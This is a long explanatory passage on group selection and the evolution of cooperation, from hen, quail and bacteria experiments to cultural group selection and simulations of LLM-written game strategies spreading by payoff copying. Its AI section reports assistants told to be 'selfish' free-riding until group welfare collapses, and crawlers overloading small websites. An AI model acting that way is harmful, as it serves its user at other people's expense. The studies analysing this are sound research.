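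The experiment shows how quickly selecting by cage can work. Its comparison line was not selected at all, so it doesn't show what would have happened if Muir had bred from the best individual layers. An experiment with Japanese quail comes closer to testing that difference. Researchers bred two lines for higher weight at six weeks, giving the birds limited access to food. In one line they considered only how a bird's genes affected its own weight, while in the other they also considered how those genes affected its cage-mates.

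*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a rabbit study, describes an experiment in which two lines of quail went through 23 rounds of selection. The line bred for birds' effects on both themselves and their neighbours gained about 0.52 grams per round. The line bred only for birds' effects on themselves gained no weight, and its deaths rose by 0.32 per round. Selection in the second line had apparently favoured birds that grew at their neighbours' expense, so worse neighbours cancelled out each bird's advantage. Both figures are only about twice their stated uncertainty, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

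Similar results have come from other species. In *Arabidopsis*, a small flowering plant, selecting groups changed leaf area, but selecting individuals did not. Flour beetles responded to group selection for both larger and smaller populations, even though the experimenter had formed the groups at random.

The beetle result is consistent with the rule that random groups differ less as they grow. Small random groups still differ somewhat, and an experimenter can select on those differences by breeding only from the best groups. In nature, it is rare for only the best groups to reproduce. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* states that group selection is most effective when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members, and leave no survivors if they fail. It adds that most biologists consider this combination rare.

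### Bacteria that share a defence

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, reproduced the reversal from the two-group example in living cells. They engineered two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. The producer strain made a signalling molecule that leaks out of the cell and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance in every cell it enters. The other strain had the resistance gene but did not make the molecule, so it relied on the producers. Producers also glowed green, so the researchers could count them.

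The researchers grew mixtures with different shares of producers in a medium containing the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers within each mixture, but mixtures with more producers grew more overall. The correlation between a mixture's final size and its initial share of producers was 0.988. When they pooled ten mixtures that had started with 10% to 95% producers, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points. They repeated this 19 times with very similar results.

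After making the groups different on purpose in that experiment, the researchers let differences arise by chance. They diluted an evenly mixed culture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only a few founding cells, let the cells grow, and pooled them again. They tried averages from about 2 to 200 founding cells per well, and producers gained when the average was small enough.

Producers grew from 10% of the population to more than 95% after five cycles with an average of two to three founders per well. Their share could start to rise because small founding groups sometimes contain only producers by chance. With an average of 2.5 founders, about one producer in ten lands in a well without any non-producers, compared with about one in 30 million when the average is 19.

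Producers depended on the researchers mixing the wells at the right time, as well as on small founding groups. If the researchers had let the cultures grow until they stopped, wells with few producers would have caught up in size with the more cooperative ones.

Groups can be too small for cooperation when cooperators need each other. *Population dynamics of microbial cross-feeding are determined by co-localization probabilities* models two kinds of cooperator that each supply something the other lacks. With less than one founder per compartment on average, the partners rarely meet. With about ten, almost every compartment has plenty of both, so cheaters do well everywhere. Cooperators do best with an average of one or two.

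### Group selection or kin selection?

Muir's cages held sisters, and most of the cells in a well descended from two or three founders, so many biologists would describe both experiments as kin selection. On this view, selection favors traits that raise an individual's inclusive fitness, which is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

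For the public goods game, inclusive fitness gives the same threshold for R as the earlier calculation from differences between groups. In a group of 4 with r = 2, a contributor gives up 0.5 and the other three gain 1.5 in total. Contributing raises inclusive fitness if R × 1.5 is greater than 0.5, so R must be above 0.33.

Traulsen and Nowak presented their model as a case of group selection that kin selection did not adequately describe. Critics then derived the same results from kin selection theory. In the model, offspring stay in the group where they are born and groups multiply by splitting, so group members are related through recent common ancestors even without any preference for living with kin.

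This equivalence doesn't justify the older idea that a trait will evolve because it is good for the group. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* points out that the older idea ignores the advantage free riders have inside each group, whereas modern theories of group selection include it. More recently, Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, examine which research questions group and multilevel selection theory are useful for answering.

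Cooperation among thousands of people is hard to explain by genetic selection. Most members of a large society are barely related, and migration and marriage keep neighbouring societies genetically similar. Genetic differences between large groups are therefore usually too small for selection between groups to outweigh selection for free riding within them.

### Cultural group selection

Groups can differ in their customs even when they hardly differ genetically, because newcomers can adopt the local customs but keep their own genes. In *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), Richerson, Baldini and colleagues argue that competition between groups with different customs helps explain why people cooperate in societies of thousands or more.

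One argument starts with the within-group part of the Price equation. Punishment can stop free riders from spreading within a group, but it can also sustain almost any norm, including a harmful one. Different groups may therefore settle on different norms, and competition between groups then affects which norms become common. People's tendency to copy the majority around them would also help keep groups distinct.

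Norms that help a group can spread in three ways:

- **Replacement:** Groups with better norms grow, found new groups or defeat their neighbours in war.
- **Imitation:** People copy the norms of more successful groups.
- **Migration:** People move to groups that work better and adopt their norms.

A beneficial custom spreads slowly when groups that have it must replace groups that don't. Researchers used records of group extinctions in Papua New Guinea to estimate that such a custom would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region this way. Imitation and migration can spread it faster because no group has to die out.

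Richerson and colleagues used international and regional surveys to estimate F for beliefs and behaviour, comparing nations, ethnic groups, religions and other communities. The values were consistently above 0.01, and some were above 0.6. They also cite a comparison of neighbouring groups in which cultural differences were about ten times as large as genetic ones. Under the rule F > 1/r, a tenfold increase in F cuts the r needed for cooperation to a tenth. Cooperation needs r to be above 100 if F is 0.01, above 10 if F is 0.1 and above 1.7 if F is 0.6.

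The surveys don't directly measure the variation between groups that the theory depends on. Their questions cover topics such as immigration, religious rules and state control of the economy, and groups that disagree about those may not differ in how often their members free-ride. Experiments come closer to measuring it. In one Tanzanian village, members of the Sukuma ethnic group made some of the highest average offers ever recorded in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. The Pimbwe, who live in the same village, made low offers. The Sukuma also have an elaborate institution for governing villages, which the Pimbwe lack, and they organise public goods much more effectively.

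If selection acts on groups with different cultures, people should be more willing to cooperate with outsiders whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew (2020) tested this prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. They recorded the norms and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding societies: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups when the groups' cultures were more similar.

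That result fits the theory, but it could have other explanations. Groups that have long traded or intermarried may have become more alike because they cooperated. People may also find it easier to trust those whose rules they understand, whether or not their groups ever competed. The sample is also small, because nine clans provide few independent comparisons however many people the researchers interview.

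### Do people copy norms or use them?

Some critics doubt that copying the majority would help cooperation. *Why humans might help strangers* reviews models in which conformity makes it harder for helping to evolve. It also questions whether people would keep following a custom that harms them when they could do better by ignoring it.

The models' results differ partly because their starting assumptions differ. Conformity works against rare behaviours, so a few cooperators in a group of free riders tend to copy the free riders. But once most of a group cooperates, conformity protects cooperation from a few free riders who migrate in. Defenders of cultural group selection reply that the critical models give too little weight to this second situation, in which groups have already settled on different norms and adapt fast enough to stay different despite migration. Conformity then helps preserve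 cooperative groups, but it doesn't explain how the first one arose.

Another objection is that large-scale cooperation may be a side effect of instincts that evolved in small groups. If our ancestors usually met the same people again, being generous to a stranger could have been sensible, and people in cities may still be generous to strangers they will never see again. The psychologists Andrew Delton and Max Krasnow, with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, proposed a version of this argument in 2011, in which people are generous in one-off encounters because they cannot be certain that they won't meet again.

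In the game with 10 and 30 cents, cooperating can be the better bet for a player who doesn't know whether the game will be repeated. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat and a repeated game lasts 10 rounds on average. Cooperating in a one-off game costs 10 cents. Always defecting in a repeated game earns 30 cents instead of about 200, a loss of 170. Cooperation is therefore the better bet if the chance of a repeated game is above about 6%.

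Matthew Zefferman, one of Richerson's co-authors, replied in 2014 that the argument fails if people can make amends. A player who defects once, discovers that the game is repeated and then restores cooperation earns about 183 cents, only 17 less than someone who cooperated from the start. With that option, cooperating first earns more on average only if the chance of a repeated game is above 37%. Delton and Krasnow defended their result with a replication the same year. The dispute depends partly on how readily our ancestors forgave a first offence, which is hard to know.

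Even if Delton and Krasnow are right about pairs, their explanation doesn't easily extend to large groups, where reciprocity between a few individuals does little to sustain cooperation. A universal instinct also cannot by itself explain why the Sukuma and Pimbwe behaved so differently. Some evolutionary psychologists propose that local conditions may bring out different responses from the same instinct, but these two groups live in the same village. Richerson and colleagues also note that some social institutions resemble those of historically related societies, which suggests that people inherit them rather than devise them anew.

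Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people adopt norms as passively as theorists of cultural group selection suppose. Smith argues that people evaluate norms and institutions, and design and change them to serve their own interests. The irrigation associations that Ostrom described in the Philippines fit this account well, because farmers who need a dam have a reason to agree on rules for repairing it even if no rival association threatens them.

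Both explanations can be true. Farmers might design a rule for their own benefit, and neighbouring villages might then copy it because it works. Richerson and colleagues' reply to commentators, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* (2016), reports that most commentators accepted some role for cultural group selection, though some were much more sceptical. The original article doesn't claim to measure how large that role is compared with reciprocity, kinship or self-interest.

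Field researchers can at least check whether cultural group selection occurs. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, a study of lobster fishers who defend shared territories, sets two requirements: groups must differ in some custom or institution, and some versions of it must spread between groups faster than others. Records of when each group adopted a practice can provide evidence of both. But a rule designed by self-interested fishers could also meet both requirements, so these records would settle the disagreement with Smith only if they also showed why the fishers adopted the rule.

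## What spreads when AI agents are copied for their payoffs

People who use AI assistants can copy each other's setups, just as fishers can copy a rule that works for a neighbouring group. Suppose two people compare the assistants that buy concert tickets for them, and one person keeps getting better seats. The other may switch to the same model, or give their own assistant the same instruction, such as "put my interests first". Neither has to know how the assistant gets its results or what it does to other buyers. If enough people switch, the setups that earn most for their own users become common, even if they leave everyone worse off.

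### The Fermi rule

Simulations of this process often use the Fermi rule. A user picks another user at random and copies that user's setup with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

where π_other and π_own are the two users' payoffs and β is the strength of selection. If β is 0, users copy half the time, whoever earned more. If β is very large, they copy anyone who earned more and nobody who earned less.

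Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs so that a user's lowest possible payoff is 0 and the highest is 1, and they set β to 1 in their main experiments. Two users' payoffs can then differ by at most 1, so the copying probability lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even a user with the best possible payoff, when compared with one who has the worst, copies them 27% of the time. The S-shaped curve is nearly straight within this range, so the replicator equation, which Fontanari derived for straight-line copying, is a fair approximation.

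Even such noisy copying has large effects if one setup keeps earning more. In the public goods game with r = 2 and random groups of 4, an agent that always contributes earns 0.5 less per round than one that never does, or 0.25 less on the rescaled payoffs. Contributors then copy free riders with probability 0.56, and free riders copy contributors with probability 0.44. This copying alone would shrink contributors from half of the population to a twentieth in about 24 generations.

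### Three models, three games and 512 users

Willis and colleagues wanted to know which setups would spread if users copied each other like this. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for the public goods game, the collective-risk game and the common-pool resource game. Half the requests used a "Collective" instruction, with a word such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half used a "Selfish" one, with a word such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". For each request, the model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned the description into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, instruction and game.

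The programs play for 20 rounds. They are told how many of the others cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones, and most respond to this information. A typical Collective program from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes in the first round of the public goods game and then only if at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. A typical Selfish program from the same model keeps its unit at first and contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed in two consecutive rounds. If fewer than half of them contribute in two consecutive rounds, it never contributes again.

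The simulated population has 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, users play in random groups, of 4 in one experiment and 64 in another, until each has played four games. Each user then compares results with one other user and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy them. A user who copies takes over the other's model and instruction but draws a new program from the matching set, because people rarely know exactly what strategy someone else's assistant follows. In each generation, a user also has a 0.25% chance of switching to another model at random and a 0.25% chance of switching to the other instruction.

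The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs, each lasting 2,000 generations. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest total possible in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Group size | Welfare efficiency | Users with a Collective instruction | Most common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
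| Public goods | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

In the public goods game, a user ends up with about 1.65 units a round in the groups of 4 and 1.04 in the groups of 64. If nobody contributed, each user would have 1. In the common-pool game, the average user harvests about 39 of a possible 42 units over 20 rounds in the small groups and 10 in the large ones.

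The large groups' score of 23% in the collective-risk game is slightly worse than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. Contributing nothing isn't the worst outcome, because a group that misses the threshold by a single contributor has almost half of its members giving up their units for nothing. A group of 4 with no contributors would score only 14%.

An assistant's instruction also doesn't reliably predict how much it will contribute. In the public goods game, welfare efficiency is the share of possible contributions that players make. In the groups of 4, efficiency was 65% but only 40% of users had a Collective instruction, so assistants told to be selfish must have made at least 25 percentage points of the contributions. In the groups of 64, 11% of users had a Collective instruction but players made only 4% of possible contributions, so the Collective assistants as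 a group must have contributed less than half of what they could.

In the common-pool game, much of the small groups' success came from the spread of one model, Gemini. It had 84% of the users there, split almost evenly between the two instructions.

### Fixed mixtures of up to 256 agents

To separate the effect of group size from the effect of copying, Willis and colleagues also tested groups whose mix of programs stayed fixed. For each model, they combined its Collective and Selfish programs in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

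In the common-pool game, groups made up entirely of Claude's or GPT's Collective programs reached high welfare at every size. When most of the programs were Selfish, these two models' groups did worse as they grew. Gemini's programs did well in groups of 4 with any mixture, but in groups of 64 even its Collective programs reached only 50%.

In the public goods game, Gemini's welfare stayed fairly high even when every program was Selfish, because its Selfish programs were more likely to contribute in the first round. Welfare for Claude and GPT depended far more on the mix of Selfish and Collective programs, and it collapsed when the Collective share was around 40%. GPT's groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest possible total.

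In the collective-risk game, too little cooperation lowers welfare, but so does too much, because contributions beyond the threshold add nothing. The models therefore did best when about half of the programs were Collective. To achieve high welfare, Claude needed about 40% of programs to be Collective, GPT 45% and Gemini 50%. With larger shares, the programs contributed more than the group needed. That also helps Selfish setups spread, since a user who contributes less then earns more without putting the project at risk.

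A large group of these programs can therefore cooperate if enough of them have a Collective instruction. Copying reduces the share with that instruction to levels at which the group fails to cooperate.

### Does group selection protect small groups?

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection sustains cooperation in groups of 4, because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of Collective users.

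This explanation fails for users who always contribute. Muir's hens shared cages with their sisters, but the simulation forms groups at random, and by the Price equation, selection then favours contributing only if r is greater than n. An unconditional contributor earns on average 1 − r/n less per round than a free rider, even counting the groups in which everyone contributes. If Collective programs always contributed and Selfish ones never did, about 2% of users in either experiment would have the Collective instruction, and only because of random switching. The actual shares were 40% and 11%.

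Conditional strategies can rescue the explanation. Take a program that contributes in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else did, and let it compete with free riders who never contribute. In a mixed group it loses something in the first round and nothing later. In a group of its own kind, it gains an extra unit in each of the other 19 rounds. If x is the share of users with this program, it earns more than free riding when

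19 × x^(n − 1) > 1 − r/n

With r = 2, x must be above 30% in groups of 4 and above 95% in groups of 64. Group selection can therefore work here even when groups are formed at random, but only because the game is repeated and the programs respond to each other.

Many of the programs are more lenient than this. For instance, GPT's typical Collective program contributes as long as half of the group does. If 40% of users have it and the rest begin by keeping their units, a user with this program finds enough other contributors in 78% of groups of 4 but only 9% of groups of 64. At 30%, the figures are 66% and 0.1%. The share of contributors varies enough between small groups that some keep cooperating, while in large groups it stays close to the population's share, so they tend to fail together. In groups of 4, lenient programs still earn less than free riders, but the gap is much smaller than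 it is for unconditional contributors.

Weak selection matters more when the payoff gap is small. Suppose conditional play cuts the Collective instruction's disadvantage in groups of 4 from 0.5 to 0.05 per round. Random switching between instructions would then keep about 16% of users on it, compared with 2% before. Some of the cooperation in small groups may therefore survive because users are slow to abandon an instruction that earns only slightly less.

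Willis and colleagues tested how much their results depend on selection strength by running the simulation with β set to 0.25 and to 4. The table gives welfare efficiency, with the share of Collective users in brackets.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 71% (53%) | 65% (40%) | 49% (18%) |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 19% (23%) | 4% (11%) | 1% (4%) |
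| Collective risk, groups of 4 | 67% (26%) | 57% (18%) | 56% (24%) |
| Collective risk, groups of 64 | 26% (24%) | 23% (9%) | 24% (3%) |
| Common pool, groups of 4 | 83% (61%) | 91% (56%) | 94% (12%) |
| Common pool, groups of 64 | 24% (36%) | 15% (19%) | 8% (6%) |

Small groups did better than large ones at all three selection strengths, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of β. The share of Collective users does vary with β, and in the public goods game with groups of 4 it fell by more than half when β rose from 1 to 4. This supports the idea that weak selection had been helping them survive.

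But weak selection cannot be the whole explanation. Without selection, the two instructions would each average 50%, so weakening selection can only move the Collective share towards 50%. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, that share was 56% at a β of 1 and 61% at a β of 0.25, so Collective users must have had an advantage at those values. The advantage disappeared at a β of 4, when 87% of users had Gemini with a Selfish instruction, but welfare was at its highest. Gemini's Selfish programs are restrained enough in small groups that their spread did no harm.

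A second check is harder to interpret. Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, and the results barely changed. In the public goods game with groups of 4, the Collective share stayed at 40% and welfare went from 65% to 63%. Cooperation should have weakened, because playing more games evens out users' luck in the groups they join, which they describe as the signal on which group selection acts. The result is evidence against the idea that Collective users depend on a few lucky draws. It is still consistent with the version with conditional strategies, in which Collective users can earn more on average, because playing more games doesn't change the average.

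### Groups of six in a larger population

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept groups at six players and increased the population from 6 to 30. They found that selection began to favour a more cooperative model, which at first seems to suggest that larger populations help cooperation.

The study used a collective-risk game in which each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, which is 20 per player when split equally, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all the players' savings with probability p. The group does best by collecting exactly 120 units if p is above one half, and by contributing nothing if p is below one half.

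The five models were Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of them hardly responded to the risk. When Gemini played with copies of itself, it contributed its fair share at every risk level, even at zero risk, where contributing helped nobody. When told in the prompt that only its own payoff mattered, Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk but still contributed its full share when the risk was 10%. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, so its groups almost always missed the target.

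Huynh and colleagues also mixed the models in pairs and used the payoffs to calculate which models would spread under the Fermi rule. In a population of 6, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen at every risk level they tested. In a population of 30, with groups of six formed at random, it favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.

In a simplified example, p is 0.9, five players contribute 20 units each, and a sixth skips the last round and contributes 18. The group collects 118 and misses the target. Each fair-share player has 20 units left and a 10% chance of keeping them, worth 2.0 on average. The player who skipped has 22 left, worth 2.2. That player would have kept 20 for certain by contributing the last 2 units, but in a population of six, copying depends only on who has a higher payoff than the other five.

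In a population of 30, fair-share players meet the one player who skips only 17% of the time. They earn 16.9 on average, while the player who skips earns 2.2. Even in a population of seven, fair-share players would earn 5.0. This fits the calculation by Huynh and colleagues, in which the winner already changes at seven or eight agents. Fair-share players also have a chance of becoming common when they start out rare, because a lone fair-share player earns 2.0, only slightly less than the 2.2 earned by the players who skip.

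The actual games were less clear-cut, and five copies of Gemini with one copy of Qwen still reached the target in 11 of 30 games. But selection did make the single group less likely to reach the target, as predicted. At p = 0.9, groups chosen by selection in a population of 6 reached it 47% of the time, compared with 76% when Huynh and colleagues chose the model at random.

These results are consistent with those of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups within a fixed population of 512, whereas Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups small. A bigger population helps in Huynh and colleagues' game because hurting one's own group no longer improves one's standing relative to everyone else. The incentive to hurt others in the group was already weak in Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, since a user shares a group with only 63 of the other 511 users in any one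 game. Free riding spread there because free riders earned more for themselves, and adding more groups of 64 would not change that.

The fair-share model would probably do worse in larger groups too. If 5% of a population skips the last round, 74% of random groups of six contain nobody who skips it, but only 4% of groups of 64 do. The model contributes exactly its share, so it doesn't make up for even one player's missing contribution. Huynh and colleagues did not test other group sizes, so this is a prediction.

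Their result also depends on strong selection. They set β to 1 without rescaling the payoffs, so a lead of 2 units out of 40 gives an 88% chance of being copied. In the main experiments by Willis and colleagues, even the largest possible lead gives a lower chance than that. The winners changed under weak selection, and they could also change when one of the five models was missing.

At low risk, selection favoured Qwen in both populations, and everyone did poorly. At p = 0.1, six players who each contribute 18 units and miss the target end up with 19.8 units each on average, compared with 36 if nobody had contributed. Copying can only spread strategies that some agents already use, and none of the five models habitually kept all its units when the risk was low.

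### When the instructions themselves evolve

Willis and colleagues let users choose between two kinds of instruction. In other simulations, the wording of the instructions changes as they spread. Huynh and colleagues cite one example, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026). The prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

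People who each choose the assistant that gets them the best results are selecting individuals, like a farmer who breeds from the best hen. A company that compares whole teams of agents and copies the prompts of the team with the best total is selecting groups, like a farmer who breeds from the hens in the best cage. Selecting groups requires someone with the authority to set every prompt in a team, and nobody has that authority over the customers of a public service.

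Cooperation can survive selection on individuals. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks. Their prompts, in English, French and Hindi, replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted in all three languages and on every network, though its stability varied by language and network. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the same kind of game, then let higher-earning strategies replace others. A bias towards cooperation appeared in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

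Both studies used two-player games, where an agent can withhold cooperation from just the partner who defected. Their results are compatible with the collapse in groups of 64, and they suggest that cooperation depends on how many agents share one game, since populations of dozens can cooperate when the agents play in pairs.

Results from evolving prompts can also be hard to interpret, because a language model that rewrites a strategy may make it kinder or harsher for reasons unrelated to payoffs. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses this "mutation bias" in connection with the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, in which new agents wrote their own strategies after advice from the survivors. Cooperation might have risen in that experiment even if the survivors had been chosen at random. The market study therefore includes a condition without selection, and it doesn't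 tell its agents the market's rules, so they can't plan around them. Willis and colleagues avoid the problem because their random switches between Selfish and Collective are equally likely in either direction.

### From simulated users to real ones

Neither main study uses records of which assistants real customers switched to, or why. Willis and colleagues assume that users learn roughly how well other people's assistants perform and imitate the successful ones. They leave out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any reason other than payoff for preferring a model. Real users may also stay with the assistant that came with their phone or that their employer pays for. Someone who dislikes pushy behaviour might keep a considerate assistant even if it gets slightly worse results.

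These omitted factors could slow or speed up the spread of selfish setups. High switching costs would slow it, as a low β does. In groups of 64, a low β still left welfare low, though slightly higher than a higher β did. Advertising could speed up the spread if companies promised customers that their assistants would beat other people's.

The simulations also don't predict how quickly a population would change. Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as a map of where the population tends to settle. If users compared results once a week, 2,000 generations would last 38 years. The models in the simulations stay the same throughout, but real developers release new ones every few months and can change how the old ones behave. Huynh and colleagues found that removing one model can change the winner, so a different model may win as the set of models on the market changes.

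The agents are also simpler than commercial assistants. Willis and colleagues used small models with little time to reason, and each program had only two actions and no way to communicate. The agents also couldn't build reputations, which the researchers recommend as one remedy for large groups. Huynh and colleagues let the models choose every move, but they ran only ten games per condition and left the player's goal out of the prompt they used to measure payoffs for selection.

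In the common-pool game, programs written under the word "collective" resembled the Selfish programs more than they resembled those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial", and this was true of all three models. A user who asks for collective behaviour may therefore get a program closer to the Selfish ones, and so may anyone who copies that user.

Willis and colleagues give one real case of AI systems overusing a shared resource. Crawlers gathering training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline. The case shows that automated agents can do this kind of damage, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour spread by imitation, because each company could have had its own reasons to download as much as possible.

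## Cooperation within a group at the expense of outsiders

The companies behind those crawlers got their data, while the small websites paid for the traffic. Similarly, the members of a group may all contribute, keep their promises and punish free riders, yet leave the wider population worse off because some of the harm falls on outsiders. In the earlier example of 128 groups of 4, every group solved its own dilemma, but everyone ended up with 0.5 instead of 1. Groups can also do harm without attacking anyone, by using resources for themselves that would have done more good elsewhere.

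### Keep it, give it to the group or give it to everyone

Suppose 12 people belong to three groups of 4, and each person has one unit. They can keep it, put it in their own group's pot, or put it in a world pot. Each group's pot doubles what it receives and divides it among the 4 members. The world pot triples what it receives and divides it among all 12 people.

| What one unit produces | Kept | Given to own group | Given to everyone |
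|---|---|---|---|
| For the giver | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| For the giver's group, in total | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| For all 12 people, in total | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A person earns most by keeping their unit, their group earns most if they put it in the group's pot, and the population earns most if they put it in the world pot. If all 12 people put their unit in the world pot, each earns 3. If one group then switches to its own pot, its members earn 4 and everyone else earns 2. Each member of that group still gives up a whole unit, so none is free-riding on the other members, but the group as a whole is free-riding on its neighbours.

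Adding more groups makes this worse if the world pot still triples what it receives. With 16 groups of 4, the giver's group gets back only 0.19 for each unit given to the world pot, instead of the 1 it gets back with 3 groups. Giving to the world pot now leaves the giver's group worse off, as well as the giver, even though the groups are no larger. To prevent this, the world pot's multiplier would have to grow with the population, from 3 for 12 people to 16 for 64.

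Researchers call this a multilevel public goods game. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game* (2026) notes that there is still less evidence on cooperation between groups than within single groups. One of the larger experiments, *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* (2025), recruited 1,401 people online for a repeated version with thresholds. People cooperated less at the global level when they could also contribute locally, but larger rewards for global cooperation reversed the decline.

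### Local and worldwide contributions in six countries

The payoffs in the table come from *Globalization and human cooperation* (2009), by Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda and colleagues. They recruited adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each person shared a local pot with three people from the same area, and a world pot with those three and two groups of four from other countries.

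Participants divided 10 tokens between envelopes marked "Personal", "Local" and "World". Each token was worth the local equivalent of 50 US cents, according to *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation*, a later analysis of the project. People made their choices one after another, and each person's payoff depended partly on what participants in earlier sessions had done. Participants did not learn the results until they had finished, so they could not reward or punish each other.

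Buchan and colleagues asked whether contact with the rest of the world makes people more or less loyal to their own group. People in more globalised countries gave more to the world pot relative to the local one, as did people whose own lives involved more international contact. But six countries are too few to separate the effect of globalisation from the effects of wealth, schooling or trust in strangers. The link between individuals' international contact and their giving may also arise because cooperative people seek out foreign contacts, rather than because those contacts make them cooperative.

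Wider loyalties don't have to weaken local ones. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, found that people who identified with humanity supported local and national goals no less strongly than global ones. This is compatible with the online experiment, in which a local option drew contributions away from the global level, because someone with 10 tokens can give more to both pots by keeping fewer.

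### Helping one's own group or harming another

A person who gives to the local pot may want to help the group or to put it ahead of its rivals. In many conflicts, these motives are impossible to tell apart because the same action helps one side and hurts the other, as when a soldier fights well.

*"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) describes a game that separates the motive to help one's own group from the motive to harm another. Two groups of three play against each other. Each player has 10 tokens, and can keep each token or put it in one of two pools. A token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. A token in the first pool gives 1 to each member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the second pool does the same, but also takes 1 from each member of the other group.

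Both pools cost the giver 1 and give the group 3, so a player who only wants to help their group has no reason to choose the harmful one. Each of the six players earns 20 if everyone keeps their tokens, 30 if everyone puts them all into the harmless pool, and nothing if everyone puts them all into the harmful pool, because the gains and losses cancel out.

Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk before playing, they contributed more to that pool but no more to the harmful one. Halevy and colleagues compared this with an older game in which the harmful pool is the only one and people do contribute to it. Much of the apparent aggression in that game may therefore come from people who want to help their group and have no other way to do it.

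The players had no history with each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, repeated the test with football fans and supporters of political parties. Even these people were mostly reluctant to harm the other side. Their dislike showed more clearly in another version of the game, where they could help their own group with or without also helping the other one. Many people who won't pay to hurt a rival will still pass up a chance to help one. In a large population, the losses from passing up such chances can be large. In the example with 12 people, when each group looks after only itself, everyone loses a third of what they could have earned, even though nobody meant to hurt anyone.

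### Did altruism and hostility evolve together?

Hostility to outsiders may help explain why people are generous to their own group. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that the two traits evolved together because groups with both won wars. They cited an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group and punished outsiders more severely than insiders for being ungenerous to a member of that group.

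In the model, each individual is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists contribute to a public good for their own group. Tolerant individuals gain from peaceful exchange with tolerant members of other groups, while parochial ones don't. Only individuals who are both parochial and altruistic fight, because fighters risk death for their group.

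Each generation, every group meets another group. Let T₁ and T₂ be the shares of tolerant members in the two groups, and let D be the difference between their shares of fighters. Then:

- the meeting is hostile with probability 1 − T₁ × T₂
- a hostile meeting leads to war with probability D
- the group with more fighters wins the war with probability (1 + D)/2, and otherwise the war ends in a draw

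Suppose 80% of one group's members are tolerant and 10% are fighters, while 50% of another group's members are tolerant and 40% are fighters. Their meeting is hostile with probability 0.6, and a hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.3, so the chance of war is 18%. If war breaks out, the group with more fighters wins 65% of the time. In Choi and Bowles's main simulations, 14% of the fighters on both sides die in any war. The losing side also loses 75% of its remaining members in this example, which is 2.5 times the 30-point difference between the groups' shares of fighters, and the winners' children replace them.

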